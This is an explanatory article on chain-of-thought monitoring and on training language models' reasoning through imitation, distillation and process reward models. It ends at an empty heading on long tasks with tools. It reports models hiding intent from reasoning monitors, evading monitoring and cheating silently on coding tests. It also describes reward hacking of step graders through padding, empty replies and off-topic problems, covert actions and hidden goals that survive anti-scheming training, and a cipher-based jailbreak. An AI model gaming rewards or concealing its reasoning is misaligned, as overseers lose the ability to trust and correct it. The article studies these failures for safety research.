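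OpenAI now also has a safety motive for preventing distillation. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents distillation as a safety issue and stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces for cybersecurity. A rival that copies the reasoning of a model skilled at hacking might acquire the skill without the safeguards. So OpenAI would have reasons to hide raw reasoning even if it stopped monitoring it.

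### The policy now, and how other developers compare

OpenAI currently aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It restated this rule in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after discovering that it had accidentally broken the rule while training several released models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. When OpenAI's own staff use Astra and similar models, monitors cover the full record of what the models do, including their chains of thought. The company also monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. However, its researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

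Anthropic describes a similar practice, which it has also breached by accident. Not every developer has such a rule. DeepSeek, for example, graded R1's reasoning for both language consistency and harmlessness during training.

Google DeepMind researchers have been prominent in arguing for monitoring. They are 11 of the position paper's 41 authors, compared with six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The paper also cites research led by Scott Emmons, of Google DeepMind, which found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the chain of thought for the task. Because the authors signed as individuals and not on behalf of their employers, the list of names is weak evidence about what any of those companies does in training, though it is good evidence that researchers across rival companies find the argument persuasive.

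### What the policy costs

Hidden reasoning leaves users worse informed. Someone who gets a surprising answer from o1 can read a summary but can't check the steps that led to it, and outside researchers can't easily test whether the reasoning is as monitorable as OpenAI reports. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its decision to hide the reasoning had disadvantages. The accidental grading shows how much outsiders have to take on trust, since OpenAI's own automated system uncovered it.

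Korbak and colleagues see the benefit of letting users read the reasoning and report problems, but fear that publishing it would create pressure to train the text to "look safe", for legal and reputational reasons. They make no recommendation on whether to publish it. DeepSeek's R1 is fairly consistent with this concern, since anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning, and DeepSeek trained that reasoning to be harmless. However, this is only one case, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons for that training. Showing users summaries instead is a reasonable compromise, because a developer can train the summariser to be polite without grading the underlying reasoning, but users then depend on the summariser's accuracy.

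A more fundamental objection is that grading the chain of thought might make models safer. In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues concede that some process supervision could substantially improve alignment, which they call "plausible, though far from clear". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A developer could use this supervision to teach a model to reason in safer ways, or to oversee tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they warn that an unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out useful methods.

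This is a sensible exception, but it would be hard to apply. If a developer grades the reasoning for good intentions and the monitor then finds fewer bad ones, the model may have improved, or it may have stopped writing its bad intentions down. To tell which, the developer needs evidence from the model's actions or from inside the network, and monitoring was attractive because such evidence is hard to get. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) try to avoid this problem by rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour.

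Monitoring can also create false confidence. A misaligned model may do its harmful reasoning in its activations and produce a harmless-looking chain of thought, and a model with information about the monitor may deliberately hide its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research. A monitor used this way doesn't have to be very accurate. Even one with many false alarms can be worthwhile if the developer can easily have the model try again after each alarm.

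Leaving reasoning unsupervised improves safety only as long as monitoring it is informative. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, responded that OpenAI should expect chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value where it matters, now or soon. He accepts that monitors reading both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Pachocki agrees that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is diminishing, but hopes that new training methods, and monitors that also read the network's activations, can recover some of it.

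## The case for training the reasoning itself

If monitoring the chain of thought is becoming less useful, developers lose less by training it. The case for doing so comes from two groups with different aims. Researchers seeking more capable models found that training a model to imitate good reasoning improves its own reasoning, often with few resources. Safety researchers argued, well before the first reasoning models, that rewarding a system only for its results is dangerous and that developers should supervise how it gets them.

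### STaR: keeping the reasoning that worked

Zelikman and colleagues got around the cost of human-written reasoning in 2022 by having the model write its own examples. They began with thousands of questions and known answers, but only about ten worked examples that included reasoning. Their method, STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), is a loop:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
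2. A program keeps the reasoning wherever the answer is correct.
3. Where the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer supplied as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint from the question.
4. The researchers train the original model to imitate everything the program kept.
5. The newly trained model returns to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

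Without step 3, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer, which is also a weakness of outcome rewards. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model is told that "grocery cart" is correct, it can work backwards to a justification. It is then trained on the question and justification without the hint, as if it had found the answer unaided.

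The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

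These scores are very low by current standards, but the second and third rows are a good argument for training on reasoning. Both rows start from the same model, and STaR without hints did better on CommonsenseQA even though it used only about 70% of the training questions. With hints, it almost matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after training on answers alone.

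### What a filter on answers lets through

STaR assumes that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better, on average, than reasoning which doesn't. That is plausible, but the filter guarantees only that the answer is right. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the other 60%. A fifth of the guesses will be right, so the filter keeps reasoning for 52% of the questions, and nearly a quarter of that reasoning came with a guess. If the answers were large numbers instead, almost none of the guesses would pass.

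Zelikman and colleagues found plenty of bad reasoning behind correct answers. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have the property mentioned in the question, then asserted that its choice had that property without giving further reasoning. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning when a question has few possible answers.

The hints cause a different problem, because in a hinted example the model knew the conclusion before it wrote any reasoning, and the training text conceals this. This resembles the earlier example of a tidy derivation that never mentions the user's note, except that STaR deliberately trains the model on this pattern. Hinted examples made up only about a tenth of the final CommonsenseQA training set, and the researchers didn't test whether these examples made the model more prone to rationalising. Still, training a model to leave out how it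 reached its answer could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Readers did find STaR's explanations convincing. The researchers asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the untrained model's, and 74% more likely to prefer it to one written by a person, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people. But these rankings measure how well an explanation justifies the answer, and a rationalisation can justify an answer very well.

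### Rejection sampling and distillation

Without the hints, STaR is rejection sampling, a simpler method in which the developer samples many solutions, discards those that fail a check, and trains the model on the rest. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups STaR with later methods of this type. Developers also use rejection sampling for modest purposes. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4 on its own correct mathematics solutions only to make it put each step on a new line. The Qwen team used a stricter filter that also checked the reasoning.

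Training a smaller model on solutions written by a larger one is called distillation. DeepSeek's success with it is the strongest practical argument for training on reasoning text. However, the smaller model also copies habits unrelated to accuracy, and it can inherit the larger model's limits.

Recent results differ on how much the filter matters. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) varied the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct. As precision rose from 25% to 100%, performance on new programming tasks rose roughly in proportion. With a strict filter, the model kept improving over successive rounds. But *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which trained models to repair structured plans, found that cleaner examples didn't reliably produce a better model when there were few of them. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has the model check its own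 solutions, so it needs no outside verifier.

### Training without a filter

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) removed the filter almost entirely in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded only empty responses and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest without running the programs or checking the answers. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, to 55.3%. All six models in the study improved.

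Zhang and colleagues propose that temperature explains how a model can learn from its own unchecked work. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At some points in a program, only one token is right, and a low temperature helps the model choose it. At others, such as the choice between a loop and a recursive function, several continuations could work, and a higher temperature lets the model try them. No single temperature suits both. The team sampled at altered temperatures and usually cut off the least likely tokens. Training on those samples made the model favor fewer tokens where only one was right, but left it several options elsewhere. Adjusting the original model's temperature without training never raised its score above 43.5%.

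The team then tried to break the method by sampling at a very high temperature without cutting off unlikely tokens. About 62% of the resulting samples contained no usable code, and some drifted into multilingual gibberish. After training on these samples, the model still scored 48.1%.

Zelikman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that sampling at higher temperatures consistently made their models worse and that the written arithmetic gradually became meaningless. The results may differ because STaR feeds a model's output back into training over many rounds, so errors can build up, whereas the Apple team sampled only once, from a much stronger model. The Apple team also discarded unlikely tokens when it tested the model.

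The gains were smaller for models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-30B-Thinking rose from 66.1% to 68.2%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 69.1% to 74.4%. A few scores fell, including GPT-OSS-20B's chance of solving a problem within five attempts on an older set of problems, which dropped from 83.4% to 82.1%. The gibberish result matters most for the argument about training on reasoning, because if near-gibberish can raise a model's score, a higher score after imitation is poor evidence that the model learned to reason more soundly.

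### Why process supervision looked safer

Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, made the safety argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). It argued that a system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game the way people measure them. A capable enough system could tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that were easier than doing the job. Ought wanted developers to judge each step by whether it was sensible, without waiting to see how it turned out.

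People often trust work because they understand how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes. Ought's example was a review of research on iron supplements. A system could search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on a similar population, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A person can check each stage without knowing the final answer. The approach can therefore also be used for questions such as the effect of a policy over several decades, where the outcome would arrive too late to serve as a reward.

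Ought called this "safety by construction" and thought developers should start early. Developers can nearly always raise a system's score by training all its parts together on the final result, but the parts then lose their separate meanings, which is hard to undo.

Ought's argument depends on dividing the work into small parts that people understand, each with little hidden computation. A reasoning model doesn't fit that description because one large network writes every step, and a grader sees the text but not the computation behind it. The argument therefore supports breaking tasks into separate pieces more than it supports rewarding a single model's chain of thought.

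A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea much closer to ordinary language models. The paper called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than relying on the outcome as a proxy. It found that in mathematics, a reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. Safety measures often make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

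Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, helped write the paper. In its announcement, OpenAI hoped that process supervision would prove "more performant and more aligned" outside mathematics too. Process supervision was widely regarded as the safer option at the time.

However, the experiment tested only the claim about performance. Lightman and colleagues measured how often the reward models chose a correct solution. They gave reasons to think the method is safer but did not measure its safety. They also deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never trained against the step grader and could not have learned to fool the grader.

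### What changed the view

Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later led the OpenAI research that did most to turn safety researchers against grading the chain of thought. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that GPT-4o, used as a monitor, could catch a stronger reasoning model cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. But using such a monitor's judgments in the reward could teach the model to hide its intent, so OpenAI advised other developers against it.

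Supervising a model's reasoning had little downside in 2023, but by 2025 reading ungraded reasoning had become one of the best available ways to catch a misbehaving model, and supervision could make that method less reliable.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of judgement. Lightman and colleagues' graders judged whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, and rewording a false equation doesn't make it true. Monitoring for bad intentions relies on the model to write them down, so the model can avoid detection by leaving out a sentence. Rewarding valid steps may therefore be much less risky than rewarding innocent-looking ones, although a learned grader can make mistakes about both.

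The older view still has some support. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that judge other models' answers and explain their verdicts. When researchers trained these judges only on whether the verdict was right, their reasons drifted away from those people gave. Judges that were also rewarded for matching human reasons did better on two benchmarks, by an average of 5%, than those trained on verdicts alone. The better verdicts are more persuasive evidence than closer agreement with human reasons, because a judge could learn to give human-sounding reasons without using them.

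### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a compromise that helps explain how the company could teach o1 its safety policies while saying that it couldn't train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. OpenAI says the method combines process supervision, in the form of imitation, with outcome supervision.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained for safety. It gives the model a prompt that raises a safety issue, along with the relevant policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy and then a reply. A reward model that also has the policy filters these examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and replies. The model learns the policy's content and how to apply it, even when the text isn't in the prompt.

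This resembles STaR's use of hints, since both methods supply useful information and then delete it before training. But unlike STaR's hints, the policy was a legitimate basis for the reply, and OpenAI wants the model to know it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's replies against the policy, but its input no longer includes the chain of thought. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, compares this stage to ordinary training on human feedback, with an AI judge in place of the human labellers. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct incentive to make it look compliant, though other pressure on it may remain.

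In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to pay for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace the payment. The user disguises the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

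OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, much better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The result is strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of imitating policy-based reasoning, because GPT-4o answers without reasoning first, and a model with time to think might spot more tricks however its developer trained it. Other researchers have adopted the approach, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that much of the later work uses imitation alone and achieves a rough balance between safety and usefulness.

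In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for everyday safety but wrote that it would "scare the hell out of me" as a primary strategy. It teaches a model to apply written rules carefully, which helps if the model already has roughly the right aims, but otherwise careful reasoning makes it better at doing the wrong thing. He also pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks used in the tests for models without this training, so new ones aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

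*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* extended the method beyond refusals. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work or hiding a broken rule. In tests unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of that drop probably occurred because the model recognised it was being tested, and later training for capability undid some of the benefit. The researchers also found that hidden goals could survive the training. The method can change behaviour substantially, but a low rate in tests probably overstates the improvement in real use.

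### Is imitation gentler than a reward?

Some researchers who oppose grading the chain of thought are more comfortable with deliberative alignment. They argue that training a model to imitate selected examples of good reasoning is milder than rewarding the reasoning, because the model learns to do more of something it already does and cannot search for new ways to score well with a grader.

In the earlier coding task, for example, honest work passes the tests 60% of the time and cheating always passes. Suppose a model works honestly in 80% of its attempts, cheats openly in 19% and cheats silently in 1%. A developer removes the attempts with open cheating and trains the model once to imitate the rest. If the model reproduces those examples in the same proportions, it will work honestly 98.8% of the time, and silent cheating will rise only from 1% to 1.2%.

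Suppose the filter also requires the program to pass its tests, and the developer repeats the process with fresh samples. Each round multiplies the ratio of silent cheating to honest work by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Silent cheating makes up 2% of attempts after one round and 55% after nine. This assumes that honest attempts never become more likely to pass, so a real model would probably shift more slowly. But the example shows that imitation is mild mainly because developers usually do it only once or twice. Repeated filtering becomes a form of reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues' formula implies, and can select for concealment in the same way.

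Training examples selected from a model's own reasoning keep the text it wrote while producing the answer. Rewriting that reasoning afterwards, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's solutions, can weaken the connection between the reasoning and the answer. If a developer went further and replaced a bad motive with an acceptable one, the model would be learning to give false reasons.

Even training on unedited examples could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Imitation training doesn't test whether the reply depends on the reasoning, so a model can learn to recite the policy out of habit and decide what to do on some other basis. In deliberative alignment, the model that generated the examples had the policy in its prompt, so its reasoning probably influenced its replies, but the trained model won't necessarily preserve that connection. A monitor can't treat respectful references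 to the policy as independent evidence of good intentions, because OpenAI trained the model to write them.

Training a model to imitate a small number of examples can also change how it reasons. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. The models became noticeably better at following such instructions on two sets of tests. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be better able to keep something out of it, though METR wasn't training the models to hide anything.

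## Whether rewards for single steps repay their cost

Imitation training shows a model examples of good reasoning but not where its own attempts go wrong. A process reward does show this, but someone has to judge every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward needs only one check of the answer. In early experiments in mathematics, the extra judging seemed worthwhile. Later results were more discouraging, largely because models learned to collect step rewards without solving the problem.

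### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human readers found at least one wrong step.

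Some of the models learned from final answers alone, by a method close to STaR, and others learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and one was selected by majority vote or by a reward model. Process reward models were trained on human judgements of each step, while outcome reward models were trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right.

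| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
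| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, although the answer-only method used one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem and the other used hundreds. The methods differ in the quality of their reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. An answer-only model gave the correct answer, 12, but one of its steps was "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

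The reasoning error rates are rough estimates, because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranges overlap.

The last two rows are the most relevant to step rewards, and they show no benefit from step labels. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in the outcome reward model, whose judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer, so it learned to check steps even though it was trained only on final-answer labels.

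*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar effect. A judge trained only to predict outcomes has to track errors in the steps if those errors largely determine the outcome. The effect weakens if the judge can predict the outcome from superficial features, or if bad steps can still lead to success. School arithmetic is close to the ideal case for this effect, and Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from it.

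### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels than Uesato and colleagues, who had trained their process reward model on 9,856. Lightman's dataset, OpenAI's PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. To qualify for that main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test.

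To get more from this expensive labelling, OpenAI mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that its latest process reward model had rated highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way appeared to make the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the finished process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had been trained on different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of by people. Training on step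 labels gave better results at every dataset size.

This is good evidence that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions. It is much weaker evidence for using them in reinforcement learning, which the study left out. There, every update makes the solver more likely to write whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

### Labelling steps without people

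In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with an automatic method based on game-playing programs, which can judge a position by playing it to the end many times. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model complete it eight times, and counted how many completions reached the known answer. If six of the eight succeed, the step's soft label is 0.75. Its hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained their process reward model on hard labels, which were more convenient and worked about as well as soft ones.

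A solution with ten steps needs 80 completions, while an outcome reward needs only one check of the answer. Completions from later steps are shorter, so if the steps are equally long, the 80 completions contain about as much text as 36 full solutions. Wang and colleagues labelled roughly 440,000 solutions this way. They acknowledged that the computing demands could limit the method's use, but said it still cost far less than human labelling.

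Reinforcement learning with the resulting rewards raised the scores of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step rewards added about two points on each benchmark. The study didn't test reinforcement learning with a reward from checking the answer directly, the method that later worked for R1-Zero.

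A developer pays most of the labelling cost before training, because a finished process reward model can score a whole solution in one pass. But the labels go out of date as the model being trained changes. Before Mistral was trained with reinforcement learning, using Wang and colleagues' reward model to choose among its answers to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, the reward model gave 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. The researchers thought the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved Mistral. Keeping it up to date would mean paying for more labels.

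Step labels can be produced with fewer completions by looking only for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a method that does this. It tests a step in the middle of a wrong solution, then continues in whichever half should contain the first mistake. Finding that mistake among ten steps takes at most four tests, or 32 completions, instead of the 80 needed to test every step. The method works well only if completions started before the first mistake usually succeed and those started after it usually fail, which is often untrue.

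### Errors in automatic labels

A completion shows whether the model can still reach the right answer, which is different from whether the last step was correct. The model might notice a mistake and fix it, or make a new mistake after a perfectly good step. Suppose a step is wrong, but each completion has a 10% chance of recovering. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

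so the wrong step gets a hard label of "correct" more often than not. On a very hard problem, a correct step might also have only a 10% chance of leading to the right answer, and it would then get the label "wrong" 43% of the time. Taking more samples reduces the second error but increases the first. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step, and became less accurate with more. *SCAN*, which proposes a way to clean up such labels, also finds that they both overestimate and underestimate correctness.

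Alibaba's Qwen team encountered the problem on a larger scale. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), they trained otherwise similar process reward models on labels from three sources. They tested how well each model could find the first mistake in a solution and choose among eight solutions to the same problem. The score for the first test, out of 100, combines the success rates for locating mistakes and for accepting correct solutions.

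| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake (score) | Choosing among eight solutions (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, despite having the fewest labels, but the worst at choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen attribute this to the second test counting only final answers. A model scores lower on that test when it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' results come from the same kind of test, so they may not show how well their model judged reasoning. None of Zhang and colleagues' three models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

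The Qwen team kept only solutions on which the completions and the judge model agreed about where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting model was far better at finding mistakes than one trained on all the completion labels. Careful filtering makes automatic labels much more useful, but it also increases the computation needed for each usable label. Even the model trained on PRM800K's human labels located the first mistake in only 29.8% of flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

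### Padding, repetition and empty answers

A process reward model that is occasionally wrong can still pick good solutions from a list. When used as a reward, it also has to withstand a solver that is learning to exploit it. How well it does so depends heavily on how the developer combines the step scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up, so five sound steps scoring 0.8 each earn 4.0, while fifteen filler steps scoring 0.7 each earn 10.5. The table compares this method with some alternatives.

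| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps at 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Fifteen filler steps at 0.7 | 10.5 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.7 |
| Four sound steps at 0.9 and a mistake at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus fifteen trivial steps at 0.95 | 18.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Averaging stops the filler from getting the highest score, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses average step rewards to limit reward hacking. But a model can still dilute a mistake with trivial steps, as the last row shows. Multiplying the scores penalises every extra step, including useful ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct as a possible reward. Adding these logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, and a solution with no steps would get zero, the highest possible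 total.

Researchers have observed several of these tricks in training. In experiments for *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that included the average step score led models to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Another reward was the fraction of steps that were correct, and models put the whole solution into one step, since one out of one is a perfect score. Some models also ended their answer with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader assessed that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real test fell almost to zero. Blocking this trick required rules about the answer's format, such as allowing no text after it.

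*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of the effect of adding up step scores. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, then used it to train three small Qwen models. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The reward model had given higher scores to sentences that planned a solution than to attempts to carry the plan out, so the trained model learned to write plans without carrying them out.

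Their remedy was to score a solution by its worst step. They replace each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then add up the results as usual. The fraction gives the lowest scores the most weight, and a small $T$ makes this effect stronger. With their setting of 0.1, a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets more than 99% of its weight from the 0.2. Extra steps therefore earn almost nothing.

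With this change, step rewards alone raised the benchmark average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers, and reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. That comparison leaves out the cost of the human labels used to train the reward model. It also doesn't reflect that, at around training step 270, the solver began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scored each reasoning step without taking into account whether anything came after it, so a harmless opening got a high score even when it was the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues concluded that reward hacking was inevitable if they relied on the process reward model alone.

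Checking the final answers to 10% of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC 2023, a small competition, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by less than a point. But the mixture also did best with the other two starting models, by two to three points, so combining the rewards plausibly has some benefit.

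Even checked answers were not a complete safeguard. In a run with doubled step rewards, the solver began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers withheld the answer reward from such solutions, the solver began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

Scoring by the worst step also has a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake still determines the score. The Kimi researchers were worried about this situation.

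### How much an outcome can reveal

If step rewards are expensive and easy to exploit, it matters whether a developer could learn the same things from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions a developer could, at least in terms of how much data is needed.

A small example shows why this is possible. A task has two steps. The first can be A or B, and the second can be C or D. The developer sees only these total scores:

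| | Then C | Then D |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B first | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A beats B by 0.4 whatever comes next, and C beats D by 0.3 whatever came before. The developer has learned the relative value of each step without anyone labelling one. Jia and colleagues generalise this by finding the step rewards whose totals best fit the observed outcomes. They then bound the error in predicting how well a new model will do:

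$$\text{error} \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of scored attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, up to a constant. The most important quantity is $C$, which measures how well the data cover the new model's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the model that produced the data did.

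The result assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards and that the candidates include the true reward function. It also assumes a fixed dataset of attempts, so the model doesn't gather new ones as it learns. "No harder" allows for factors that grow with the number of steps. Because the bound contains $H^{3/2}$, the number of attempts that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of $H$.

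The coverage assumption is the most problematic one for a chain of thought. In the example, A and B both lead to the same situation, where the choice is between C and D. A language model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that start differently never reach the same situation, and coverage has to apply to whole solutions. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten particular steps, $C$ is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the data requirement rises in proportion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage reduces to coverage of whole solutions when each token counts as an action. Their theorem is a good reason to doubt that step labels are always necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that outcomes are enough for long written reasoning.

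Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), including members of the same group, then studied models that gather their own data during training, as reasoning models do. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that outcome rewards can be enough here too, if coverage is good. They also constructed a task with only two steps where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes, relative to learning from step rewards, grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. Outcome rewards are therefore not guaranteed to be as efficient as step rewards.

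Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding a step with Math-Shepherd's soft label, which estimates the chance of success after that step, can favour the wrong behaviour. Rewarding the change in that chance avoids the problem. If a solution's chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.7, stays at 0.7 and then rises to 1, its three steps earn 0.2, 0 and 0.3. Filler that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing, however much of it the model writes. This protection depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which still require many completions or a learned model.

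### Long tasks with tools

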